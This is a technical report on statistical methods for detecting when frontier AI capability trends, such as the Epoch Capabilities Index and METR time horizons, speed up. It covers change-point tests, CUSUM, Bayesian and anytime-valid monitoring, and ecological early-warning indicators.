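# Detecting when AI progress speeds up from noisy benchmark trends

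## What counts as an acceleration, and what data could show one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Researchers track their progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score each model. The best scores, plotted against release dates, form a trend. Detecting an acceleration means noticing from the scores that this trend has sped up, and deciding how far to trust that finding, while the information is still useful.

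Whether AI progress has sped up matters to a company deciding how much checking its next model needs, or to a government considering whether its reporting rules still match the pace of development. Either has only a handful of new record scores a year to go on. If the last two were above the old trend, progress may have sped up, or two good models may have happened to come out close together.

Detecting an acceleration early matters chiefly because AI may come to speed up AI research. Better models would then help produce their successors sooner, leaving less time to test each generation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, name this automation of research and development (R&D) as a hypothesised route to a rapid acceleration. Some of the conditions for it already exist. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development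 inside frontier labs*, developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. A steeper benchmark trend would not show that this automation was the cause, though, because a larger training run or a new training method can also steepen it.

Some proposals for AI safety rules already depend on how an acceleration is defined and detected. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) look for common danger thresholds that all frontier companies could adopt. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm. Automated AI R&D has no single path to harm, so they use the observed rate of progress. This means choosing a measure, establishing its baseline trend, and judging whether a new model breaks that trend. The last step is a difficult statistical problem.

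### The series, and how few points they have

Most of the argument relies on two public data series. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. The series can therefore continue after any single benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. The units are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

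The other series is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026), with a confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

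Unlike the unemployment rate, neither series has a new reading every month. Most analyses also discard the majority of models and keep only the frontier series, which tracks the best score so far and has one data point for each model that beat all earlier ones. Epoch AI's analysis of December 2021 to December 2025 began with 149 models and ended with 17 frontier points, or about four a year.

The data points are also unevenly spaced in time. In the Epoch AI data of September 2026, GPT-4 set a record of 126.2 in March 2023, and nothing beat it until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 at the end of February 2024. Records then came faster, with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, setting 13 in the 21 months from September 2024. The last, Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, beat the previous record by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval more than six points wide. GPT-5.6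 Sol and Claude Opus 5 followed in July but scored about a point less, so they do not appear in the frontier series.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress. The analysts therefore repeated their fits on other versions of the data, including one that interpolates the days between records and one that keeps only the main numbered releases from three large developers.

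A line with one bend has four unknowns: a starting level, a slope before the bend, a slope after it, and the date of the bend. Seventeen points are not many for estimating four unknowns. Detecting a recent bend is even harder, since at four records a year, only about two points come after a bend that is six months old.

Developers also have data that outsiders rarely see. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to these figures and found the loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss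 does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to do things like write code. The rates at which loss and benchmark scores improve can therefore change at different times.

### Four shapes behind one fast year

In this report, an acceleration is a lasting increase in the slope of a capability trend on a stated scale. Several other things look like one at first. As an illustration, suppose an index starts at 100 and normally gains 10 points a year.

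| Shape | Gain in each of five years | Score after year 3 | After year 4 | After year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Jump in level | 10, 10, 18, 10, 10 | 138 | 148 | 158 |
| Lasting change of slope | 10, 10, 18, 18, 18 | 138 | 156 | 174 |
| Smooth upward curvature | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 136 | 152 | 170 |
| Temporary burst | 10, 10, 18, 18, 10 | 138 | 156 | 166 |

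A jump is a one-off gain, after which the old pace resumes, so every later milestone arrives earlier by the same amount of time. After a lasting change of slope, the gap to the old trend keeps widening, by 8 points a year in the example. The date of the change is called the change point, or breakpoint. The slope ratio is the slope after that date divided by the slope before it, here 18/10, or 1.8.

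The jump, the lasting change and the burst produce identical data through year 3, so no statistical method can tell them apart at that point. Data from year 4 distinguish the jump from the other two, but the burst and the lasting change remain identical until year 5.

An apparent acceleration could be a temporary burst. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cautions that a strong recent result on agentic tasks (ones in which a model acts over many steps) is a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that developers can't sustain.

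Smooth curvature counts as an acceleration because its slope rises and stays up, but it has no specific date, and nothing in particular happens in year 3. A bent line fitted to the curve will still put a bend near the middle, because a bent line must have a bend somewhere. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than the single breakpoint its detection method assumes, and its four-year analysis compared a bent line with a straight one but not with smooth exponential growth. The 2026 analysis compared eight shapes, including smooth curves. A jump combined with a steeper slope did best on three of the four measures, but several smooth curves also did well. An acceleration can combine these shapes, and a good fit for one does not rule out the others.

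### The choice of scale

Suppose the time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every six months. It grows by 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second, reaching 16 hours. Measured in hours, progress is four times as fast in the second year, but on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, the trend is a straight line of two doublings a year and shows no acceleration.

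If the doubling time then lengthens to eight months, the horizon grows from 16 hours to 128 over the next two years, a gain of 112 hours, compared with 15 in the previous two years. The curve is steeper than before on the raw scale, but growth on the logarithmic scale has slowed from 2 doublings a year to 1.5. Because both descriptions are correct, a claim of acceleration needs to state its scale. For this reason, analysts generally take the logarithm of the time horizon first, and on that scale an acceleration means a shorter doubling time.

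The ECI needs no logarithm, because steady growth in it already goes with exponential growth in the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling. Ho and colleagues, working with the index's original units, fitted

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

where C is a model's capability score. They put frontier progress at 0.55 units a year. A constant rate of that size multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), about 7.6, every year, which is a doubling about every four months.

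Either scale may be the wrong one. Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It considers relative changes in the ECI's slope meaningful, but not the absolute slope. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no proper interval scale, on which one unit would always be the same amount of "better", as one degree Celsius is always the same amount of "hotter". Lewis thinks every existing measure tracks something related to capability but clearly not identical to it.

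The objection applies to gradual curvature but not to sharp bends. Let y(t) be the trend and g any smooth, strictly increasing relabelling of the axis. The slope on the new axis is g′(y) × y′(t). Because y does not jump at a sharp bend, g′(y) is the same on both sides, so the ratio of the slopes before and after the bend does not change. For any smoothly rising curve, however, some g turns it into a straight line, so gradual curvature depends on the choice of scale.

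So Lewis's point applies most to claims that progress is curving upward, and less to claims of a sudden break. Claims of a break are only partly protected in practice, because nobody can measure a slope at an instant. With a few records a year, analysts have to average over long periods on each side of the supposed break, and over those periods the shape of the scale matters again. Others can still check a claim that the ECI's slope has doubled, but the ECI's scale isn't enough to show that AI is improving twice as fast.

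### What a good alarm would do

A smoke alarm illustrates the terms used to judge a detection method. Its false-alarm rate is how often it sounds when nothing is burning, such as twice a year when someone makes toast. Its power is the probability that it sounds when there is a fire of a given size. The size matters because an alarm that detects every burning sofa may miss most smouldering cigarettes. Its detection delay is the time between the start of the fire and the alarm sounding.

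Lead time is the time between the alarm sounding and the moment by which everyone must be out. If smoke fills the stairs five minutes after the fire starts and the alarm sounds at minute three, the lead time is two minutes, which isn't enough for a household that needs four. If the alarm sounds at minute six, the lead time is minus one minute. A more sensitive setting raises the power and shortens the delay, but it also causes more false alarms.

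A method's power to detect an acceleration depends on how large the acceleration is. The same method may have high power against a fourfold rise in slope and almost none against a rise of a fifth. Detection also has to come early enough to act on. If the slope doubles in January, the alarm comes in July and new oversight has to be in force by October, the delay is six months and the lead time is three. That lead time is too short for a government that needs a year to pass a rule.

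The false-alarm rate depends on how often someone tests the trend. A retrospective analysis tests a finished data set once, so a rate per test is adequate. Sequential monitoring repeats the test as each new data point arrives. Eight independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Successive tests on a growing series share most of their data, so the actual probability is lower, but it still rises with each test. Anyone monitoring a trend therefore needs to choose an alarm rule in advance and specify its false-alarm rate per year as well as per test.

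### Finding a change and anticipating one

Two families of methods are used to detect an acceleration, and their names are easily confused. Change-point methods look for a change that has already happened by comparing the data before some date with the data after it. They need observations from after the change, so they can detect it without delay only by luck. The bent-line fits to the ECI are change-point methods.

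Early-warning indicators, which come from ecology and climate science, are meant to signal a change before the trend itself moves. They track statistics such as the variance of a series or its autocorrelation, the degree to which each value resembles the one before. In some systems these rise as a threshold approaches, because the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. The indicators could in principle give early warning, but only if the system behaves as the theory requires, and a rise in variance does not show how large the coming change will be.

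Epoch AI describes its method for spotting a steeper slope as a possible "early warning signal" of rapid capability gains. By the distinction above, it is a change-point method, because it detects an acceleration only after it has begun, though the warning would still come before the consequences. An early-warning indicator would detect signs of an acceleration before it started.

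## What change-point theory says about how fast a change of slope can be found

Change-point methods need data from after a change, so the slow arrival of record scores limits how early anyone can confirm an acceleration. Statisticians have studied change-point detection since the 1950s, but often for factories or sensor networks that produce thousands of readings, so only some of their results apply to a series of 17 points.

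### Fitting a bend to a finished series

The usual starting point is the hinge model, a straight line with one bend:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ) + noise

Here y is the score at time t, b is the old slope and τ is the date of the bend. The last term is zero until τ and then adds c points a year, so the new slope is b + c and the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. The two segments meet at τ because the last term starts from zero.

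For a given τ, ordinary regression finds the a, b and c that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the line and the data. To find τ, the analyst repeats the fit over a grid of candidate dates and keeps the date with the smallest sum. Epoch AI scanned 5,000 dates between the 10th and 90th percentile of its date range.

The p-value that regression software reports for c at the date the scan picks overstates the evidence that the bend is real. It is meant to be the probability that a straight trend plus noise would produce a bend at least that large, but it assumes that the analyst picked the date before seeing the data. The scan picked the date because the bend looked largest there. Searching many dates, like testing a trend repeatedly, raises the false-alarm rate well above the nominal 5%.

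The mathematical difficulty is that when c is zero, the trend is a straight line and every τ gives the same fit. Brazzale and Mameli (2022), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, explain that this breaks the conditions behind the standard chi-squared table for the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit with a change than without one. In 1958 the economist Richard Quandt conjectured that the statistic for a switch between two regression lines followed a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. Two years later he simulated series of 20, 40 and 60 points and found that the distribution depended on the length of the series.

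Robert Davies worked out a usable correction in 1977 and 1987. Compute the test statistic S at every candidate date, so that at each single date it would follow a standard normal distribution if the trend were straight. Let M be its largest value and V its total variation, the sum of all its ups and downs across the scan. For a one-sided test, the corrected p-value is at most about

Φ(−M) + V·exp(−M²/2)/√(8π),

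where Φ is the normal distribution function. The first term is the ordinary p-value and the second is the price of searching. With M = 2.5 and V = 2, the ordinary p-value is 0.6% and the corrected one 2.4%. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended the result to linear models in which the noise level is itself unknown, as it is for benchmark trends. Astronomers use the same test. *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) applies it to the relation between a pulsating star's period and its brightness, to see whether one line or two describes it better.

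Econometricians mostly follow Andrews (1993), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. His "sup" tests also take the largest statistic over all candidate dates, but compare it with a table of critical values calculated for that maximum. When one coefficient may change and the scan omits 15% of the data at each end, the 5% cut-off is a little under 9, compared with 3.84 for a date fixed in advance. The table does not fit every case. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the distribution for a related test changes when the explanatory variable is a deterministic trend, such as time in a benchmark series.

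The scan has to leave out dates near both ends of the series. *A Smoothed P-Value Test When There is a Nuisance Parameter* (2015) explains that without this trimming, the largest statistic grows without limit even when nothing has changed. But trimming also excludes the most recent dates, which matter most for an early alarm. If 15% is trimmed from each end of a four-year series, the scan cannot detect a break in the last seven months.

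Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the theory in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure can test one break against none, then two against one, and stop when a further break no longer improves the fit enough. A frontier series of 17 points is long enough to estimate one break, perhaps two.

With so few points, simulation is probably the safest way to get a p-value. The analyst fits a straight line, generates thousands of artificial series from it with the same dates and noise, and scans each for its best bend. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose best bend improves the fit by at least as much as the best bend in the real data. Brazzale and Mameli describe this kind of resampling, called the bootstrap, as a natural way to recover the correct distribution if the fitted no-change model is sound.

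### What AIC and BIC do instead

Many analyses skip the test and compare models by an information criterion, a score that combines badness of fit with a penalty for complexity. With n points, k fitted quantities and a residual sum of squares RSS, the two common ones are

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k and BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n).

Under both AIC and BIC, the better model is the one with the lower score. A hinge has two more parameters than a straight line, c and τ. With 17 points, the hinge therefore has the lower AIC once it reduces the RSS by 21%, and the lower BIC once the reduction reaches 28%.

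*Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025) shows that the correct AIC penalty for a break date depends on whether the segments meet there. If they do, the penalty is 2, the same as for an ordinary coefficient, even though the scan can place τ anywhere. If the line may jump at the break, the penalty is 6. For a 17-point series, a model with both a jump and a new slope must then cut the RSS by 44% to beat a straight line, compared with 30% if the date's penalty were 2. When Nakajima and Ninomiya refitted British COVID-19 case numbers with a model that allowed segments to meet at the breaks, they inferred that some of the jumps in an earlier analysis might not exist.

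Neither AIC nor BIC has a stated false-alarm rate. Nakajima and Ninomiya derive the penalty of 2 by assuming that a break exists, which is what is in doubt. With no break, an improvement in fit just large enough to satisfy AIC would occur by chance about 5% of the time at a date fixed beforehand, and more often after a scan. More data would not fully solve this problem. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) notes that, for series that shift between flat levels, AIC's penalty is too light to guarantee the right number of changes even as the series grows without limit. BIC is stricter and is designed to pick the true model, while AIC is designed to find a good approximation to it. BIC's purpose is more relevant to deciding whether an acceleration has happened, but a simulated p-value is a more direct test than either criterion.

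### Watching a live series with CUSUM

A company that checks the trend after every release needs a rule that accumulates evidence from one point to the next. The classic rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Its recursion, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give it, is

W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + ℓ(x(n))), starting from W(0) = 0.

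The term ℓ(x) is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the new point is if the change has happened than if it has not. Points that favour the change increase W, and other points decrease it, but never below zero. The method raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

For a hand calculation, let x be a model's gap above the old trend in standard deviations of the noise, and suppose we want to detect a rise of one standard deviation. If the noise is normal, ℓ(x) = x − 0.5. In the invented series below, the first four points come from the old trend and the last four from a raised level.

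| Point | Gap x | x − 0.5 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

The high score at point 3 raises W a little, and the low one at point 4 cancels the increase. From point 5 the evidence builds up. A threshold of 2 gives an alarm at point 7, the third after the change, and a threshold of 3 gives one at point 8.

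The standard measure of false alarms is the average run length, which is the average number of points before an alarm when nothing changes. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per point. The next table uses a standard approximation by David Siegmund for the same CUSUM and converts points into time at 4.25 records a year.

| Threshold | Average run length to a false alarm | Average delay for a rise of one standard deviation |
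|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 points (9 years) | 4.4 points (12 months) |
| 3 | 119 points (28 years) | 6.4 points (18 months) |
| 4 | 338 points (80 years) | 8.3 points (24 months) |
| 5 | 938 points (221 years) | 10.3 points (29 months) |

Raising the threshold by one unit makes false alarms about three times rarer and adds about two data points to the delay. That trade is well worth making for a sensor read every second, but in a frontier series two data points take almost six months. Even when the average time to a false alarm is nine years, the chance of one within the first two years is about 20%.

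Small changes are much harder to detect. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM on a series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after point 500, which is too little to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change sooner, but it raised a false alarm at point 112. Collecting 60 observations would take two months with daily readings and 14 years with frontier records.

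No rule could do much better than CUSUM on problems of this kind. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed comparing rules that have at least a required average run length (ARL) by their average delay under the least favourable change date and the least favourable data before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, recounts his proof that CUSUM becomes optimal by this standard as the required ARL grows. According to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any required ARL. The shortest achievable delay is roughly ln(ARL)/D, where D is the average evidence per point after the change. For a rise of one standard deviation, D is 0.5, which is why each unit of threshold adds two points to the delay.

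*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* calls Lorden's standard overly pessimistic, because it assumes both the worst time for the change and the worst data before it. The standard may also be wrong for someone with a deadline, who cares less about the average delay than about the chance of an alarm in time. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) develops rules that maximise the probability of an alarm within a set window after the change, subject to a minimum average run length.

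### Where a benchmark trend departs from the textbook

The optimality proofs assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. A benchmark trend offers neither the independence nor the knowledge.

CUSUM needs an assumed size of change. In the example above, a true rise of half a standard deviation would make the average step zero, so W would wander and might take a very long time to reach the threshold. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that a poor choice of size can substantially reduce power, and describes Lorden's remedy, which tests for all changes above a minimum size at once.

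The old trend is also uncertain, because it is estimated from a few earlier records. A small error in the old slope produces gaps that widen steadily, just as a real acceleration would. *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013) deals with this by raising the alarm boundary as monitoring goes on. If m points went into the old fit and k have arrived since, the boundary includes a factor of 1 + k/m, which doubles by the time there are as many new points as old ones.

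Finally, the change of interest is in the slope, so the mean keeps climbing after the change instead of stepping up once. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) studies this case for machines that begin to wear out. The method first subtracts the old trend line, leaving gaps that hover around zero before the change and then grow linearly. The detector weights each gap in proportion to its distance from the supposed break, so the latest points count most.

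Cao and colleagues advise against analysing the gain from each record to the next, even though this turns a change of slope into a simple change of level. Each gain contains the noise of two scores, so its variance is twice that of a single score, while the signal is only one step of the new slope. In simulated readings from aircraft engines, a trend that was plain in the raw data became almost invisible in the differences between successive readings. For the same reason, the gap between the last two frontier models is poor evidence about the pace of progress.

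### Bayesian and anytime-valid monitoring

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) replaces the alarm threshold with a running probability for each possible run length, the number of points since the last change. At each new point, the run either grows by one or resets to zero. The prior probability of a reset is called the hazard. In the simplest version it is constant at 1/λ, so changes come every λ points on average. The method then weights each run length by how well it predicted the new score and rescales the weights to sum to one.

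If λ is 20 records, or a change about every five years, the odds that the trend changed at a given point are 1 to 19 before any new data. If the next score is five times as probable under a new trend as under the old, the odds become 5 to 19, a probability of 21%. A second such score raises it to 57% and a third to 87%. If λ is 8 instead, the same three scores raise it to 95%. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) explicitly treats λ as a sensitivity setting, and the method reports a change more readily when λ is smaller.

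The results are easy to use, since a decision-maker can weigh a 57% probability against the downsides of acting. But they are only as reliable as the estimate of λ, and the frontier series contains too few changes to estimate it well. The method also needs a prior for how steep a new trend might be. A vague prior spreads the predictions over a wide range, so the first few points after a break are weaker evidence of a change.

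Anytime-valid methods are newer and come with a guarantee about false alarms that survives constant checking. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build theirs on a betting argument. Imagine a gambler who bets, at each new point, against the claim that nothing has changed. The stake is multiplied by a factor L, and the rules are such that L averages at most 1 as long as the claim is true. Before every point the gambler also adds one fresh unit of money, in case the change is only just beginning. The total therefore follows the recursion

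M(n) = L(n) × (M(n−1) + 1), starting from M(0) = 0.

If nothing has changed, the bets are fair at best, so after n points the gambler should have, on average, no more than the n units paid in. M should therefore take at least 20 points on average to reach 20. In general, an alarm at M = 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, for any number of points and without any large-sample approximation.

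On the eight invented points, with L = exp(x − 0.5), M takes the values 0.8, 0.5, 2.2, 1.3, 4.7, 6.9, 32.1 and 99.4. It passes the alarm level of 20 at point 7. A CUSUM with the same guarantee needs a threshold of ln 20, or 3.0, and raises an alarm at point 8. This comparison slightly favors the e-detector, because with normal noise and a known old trend one can calculate CUSUM's true false-alarm rate and safely lower its threshold. The e-detector is useful when that calculation isn't possible.

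Shin and colleagues demonstrate it on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, using the points margin of every regular-season game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points, and looked for a change from an average margin of −1 or worse to one above 1. The detector, set to an average run length of at least 1,000 games (more than ten seasons), found the improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

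The same method would let a monitor check the AI trend after every release without invalidating the false-alarm guarantee. The starting claim could also be more cautious, such as "the slope is no higher than 10 points a year", instead of a single estimated line. The bets must still be fair under that claim, which takes care to ensure when the series contains only record scores. The AI series also has much less data, with four records a year compared with a team's 82 regular-season games, and the false-alarm guarantee does not make those records more informative.

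An organisation might want a stricter guarantee, such as a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. E-detectors can provide this, but Shin and colleagues show that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so a change in the tenth year usually takes longer to detect than the same change in the first.

### How long the wait is

The time it takes to find a change of slope can be derived from the textbook formula for the error in a fitted line. The derivation and numbers in this part are this report's own.

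Suppose records arrive at r a year, with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and the slope rises by δ. After T years there are rT new points. Fit a line to those points alone. The variance of its slope is σ² divided by the sum of squared distances of the dates from their mean. For dates spread evenly over T years, that sum is about rT × T²/12, so

variance of the new slope ≈ 12σ²/(rT³).

Detection requires δ to be at least z standard errors, where z depends on the acceptable error rates. Setting δ² = z² × 12σ²/(rT³) and solving for T gives

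T ≈ (12z²σ²/(rδ²))^(1/3).

The 17 records in Epoch AI's four-year series give r ≈ 4.25. The fit statistics that Epoch AI published imply a residual sum of squares of about 138, which puts σ at roughly 3 ECI points. A z of 2.5 corresponds to one test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power (1.64 + 0.84). For the slopes that Epoch AI fitted before and after its 2024 break, 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, δ is 7.2 and

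T ≈ (12 × 6.25 × 9/(4.25 × 51.8))^(1/3) ≈ 1.45 years, or about 17 months.

A doubling from 15.5 to 31 points a year would take about 10 months to detect. Four evenly spaced records after the break would be enough, since they would put the new slope 2.7 standard errors above the old one. With only three records, the difference would be 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to count as a detection.

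| Change in slope (ECI points a year) | Separate line after the break | Line that must join at the break |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 to 15.5 | 17 months | 11 months |
| 15.5 to 18.6 (a fifth faster) | 31 months | 19 months |
| 15.5 to 23.3 (half as fast again) | 17 months | 10 months |
| 15.5 to 31 (doubling) | 10 months | 7 months |

The last column shows the effect of using a joined line, in which the new segment has to start where the old one ended. The analyst no longer has to estimate the new segment's level, so the 12 in the formula becomes a 3 and the wait falls by 37%. This reduction requires that the level doesn't jump, because part of any jump would show up as a steeper slope in a joined line. Cao and colleagues derived the same cube-root form in a different way. For a single series, their approximate average delay matches the joined-line version exactly when their alarm threshold equals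 z²/2.

Because of the cube root, no single improvement shortens the wait by much. Doubling the number of records a year would cut it by 21%. Halving the noise would cut it by 37%, the same as quadrupling the number of records, so better measurement of each model may be a more realistic aim than more models.

Because of the cube root, limiting false alarms from repeated checking also adds only modestly to the delay. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the 11 months in the first row of the table correspond to a threshold that guarantees an average of about five years between false alarms, if the old line and the size of the change are known. Raising that guarantee to 50 years lengthens the average delay to 13 months. The delay for a level shift would grow proportionally more, because it is directly proportional to the threshold.

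Not knowing the date of the break lengthens the wait. If the scanned statistic has a total variation of 2, Davies's formula raises the 5% cut-off from 1.64 to about 2.2. The waits of 17 and 10 months for a separate line then become about 20 and 12 months. The formula assumes evenly spaced records with independent errors, but one unusually strong model can keep later models out of the frontier series for months. Simulation can relax these assumptions, and Ho and colleagues used it to test their detection method.

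Uncertainty about the old slope can hinder detection the most. If the old trend ran for T₀ years, the estimate of its slope has a variance of 12σ²/(rT₀³), which adds to the variance of the new slope's estimate. Detecting a doubling from 15.5 points a year then takes 11 months instead of 10 if the old trend ran for two years, and 15 months if it ran for one. After only one year of old trend, this method could not detect the rise from 8.3 to 15.5 at these error rates, however long anyone waited, because the old slope alone would be uncertain by 5 points a year. If accelerations came about a year apart, each new trend would end before anyone had measured it well enough to tell when the next one began.

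## Why some systems give warning before a threshold, and whether AI progress is one of them

Confirming an acceleration with a change-point method takes months of data from after the change. An early-warning indicator would avoid that wait, but only if AI progress behaved differently shortly before it sped up. Some lakes, climates and brains behave differently before a sudden shift. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Nature* in 2009, and a version of their review is a chapter of Dakos's *Expecting the Unexpected* (2011). The mathematics behind the indicators shows which properties a system must have for a warning to appear.

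### How slowing down arises

A shallow lake can stay clear while nutrients wash into it, because underwater plants keep the water clear, which in turn helps them grow. Past a certain level of nutrients, the plants fail and the lake turns murky. Reducing the nutrients slightly doesn't restore it, because plants struggle to return in murky water.

The simplest equation with a threshold of this kind is

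dx/dt = r − x²,

where x is the state of the system and r measures how favourable conditions are. When r is positive, x settles at √r, since it rises from just below that value and falls from just above it. The equation has a second balance point at −√r, but an unstable one: if x drops below it, x keeps falling. As conditions worsen and r shrinks to zero, the two balance points meet and vanish, and x has nowhere left to settle. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation.

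Now push x a small distance ε away from √r. Substituting √r + ε into the equation and ignoring the tiny ε² term gives

dε/dt = −2√r·ε = −λε, so ε(t) = ε(0)·exp(−λt).

The recovery rate λ equals 2√r, so it falls to zero at the fold. This is critical slowing down.

Weather and chance disturb a lake all the time, so nobody has to push it to see this. Suppose we add random disturbances of strength σ to the equation and take a reading at every interval Δt. A fraction exp(−λΔt) of each deviation remains at the next reading. This fraction is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between neighbouring readings. The disturbances add σ² to the variance V per unit of time and recovery removes 2λV, so the two balance when V = σ²/(2λ). *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the same two formulas, with λ defined as a negative number.

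With Δt and σ both equal to 1, the indicators change as follows.

| Recovery rate λ | Time to recover halfway | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance | Share of the original r remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5 | 1% |

As λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance increases tenfold. But most of the rise comes late. If r declined steadily to zero over ten years, λ would fall to 0.5 with two and a half years left before the threshold, and to 0.1 with only five weeks left. At some other kinds of threshold, λ falls in proportion to the remaining distance, which spreads the signal more evenly.

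### What the method needs

The derivation assumes a force that pulls the system back to a resting state; without one, there is no recovery time to measure. A system that has such a force may still give no useful signal. Honey bees hold their hive near a set temperature, yet *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports no warning that a beekeeper could have acted on.

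The approach to the threshold must also be slow compared with the recovery. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain that readings must be frequent enough to follow individual recoveries, while the outside pressure must change much more slowly. Real systems often don't meet this condition. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* describes a case where recovery should, in theory, slow before the threshold, but poorly separated time scales obscured the signal.

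The noise should stay steady, because the variance, V = σ²/(2λ), rises when the random shocks get stronger as well as when recovery slows. If σ² doubles, so does the variance, even if the threshold is no nearer. The autocorrelation does not depend on σ, so analysts like to see both indicators rise together. Even a joint rise can mislead, because a new measuring instrument can shift both indicators, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn.

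Occasional very large shocks cause a different problem. *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) studies this kind of noise, called α-stable noise. Its variance need not settle at a finite value and can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to a threshold. Layritz, Rammig and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signs for tipping points in systems with non-Gaussian α-stable noise*, list normally distributed noise among the method's key assumptions and note that this assumption fails in many ecological systems.

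Finally, the method needs a long, regular record. Analysts slide a window along the series, compute the indicator inside each window and test whether it trends upward. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest starting with a window about half the length of the record and including at least 30 to 50 observations in each window, which implies a record of at least 60 to 100 observations.

A rough calculation supports numbers of that size. An autocorrelation of φ, estimated from n points, has a standard error of about √((1 − φ²)/n). If we compare two separate windows and require a difference of 2.5 standard errors, as in the earlier calculation for a change of slope, we need about 23 points in each window to tell an autocorrelation of 0.37 from one of 0.90. Telling 0.37 from 0.61, which would give an earlier warning, takes about 160 points in each window.

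The analyst first has to remove the long-term trend, because any trend left in the data makes neighbouring points more alike, which by itself raises the autocorrelation. Removing too much variation can erase the signal. Dakos acknowledges that results depend on the choice of filter.

### Changes that come without warning

Some sudden shifts happen while λ stays well above zero. Random noise alone can push a system out of a stable state, and the average wait for this grows roughly as exp(ΔV/σ²), where ΔV is the depth of the state's basin and σ is the strength of the noise. If the exponent starts at 5 and the noise becomes 20% stronger, the exponent drops to about 3.5 and the average wait shrinks by almost 80%. The variance rises by 44%, but the autocorrelation does not change.

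An outside shock can do the same in one step. For example, a single heatwave can bleach a coral reef without any earlier change inside the reef that an indicator could detect.

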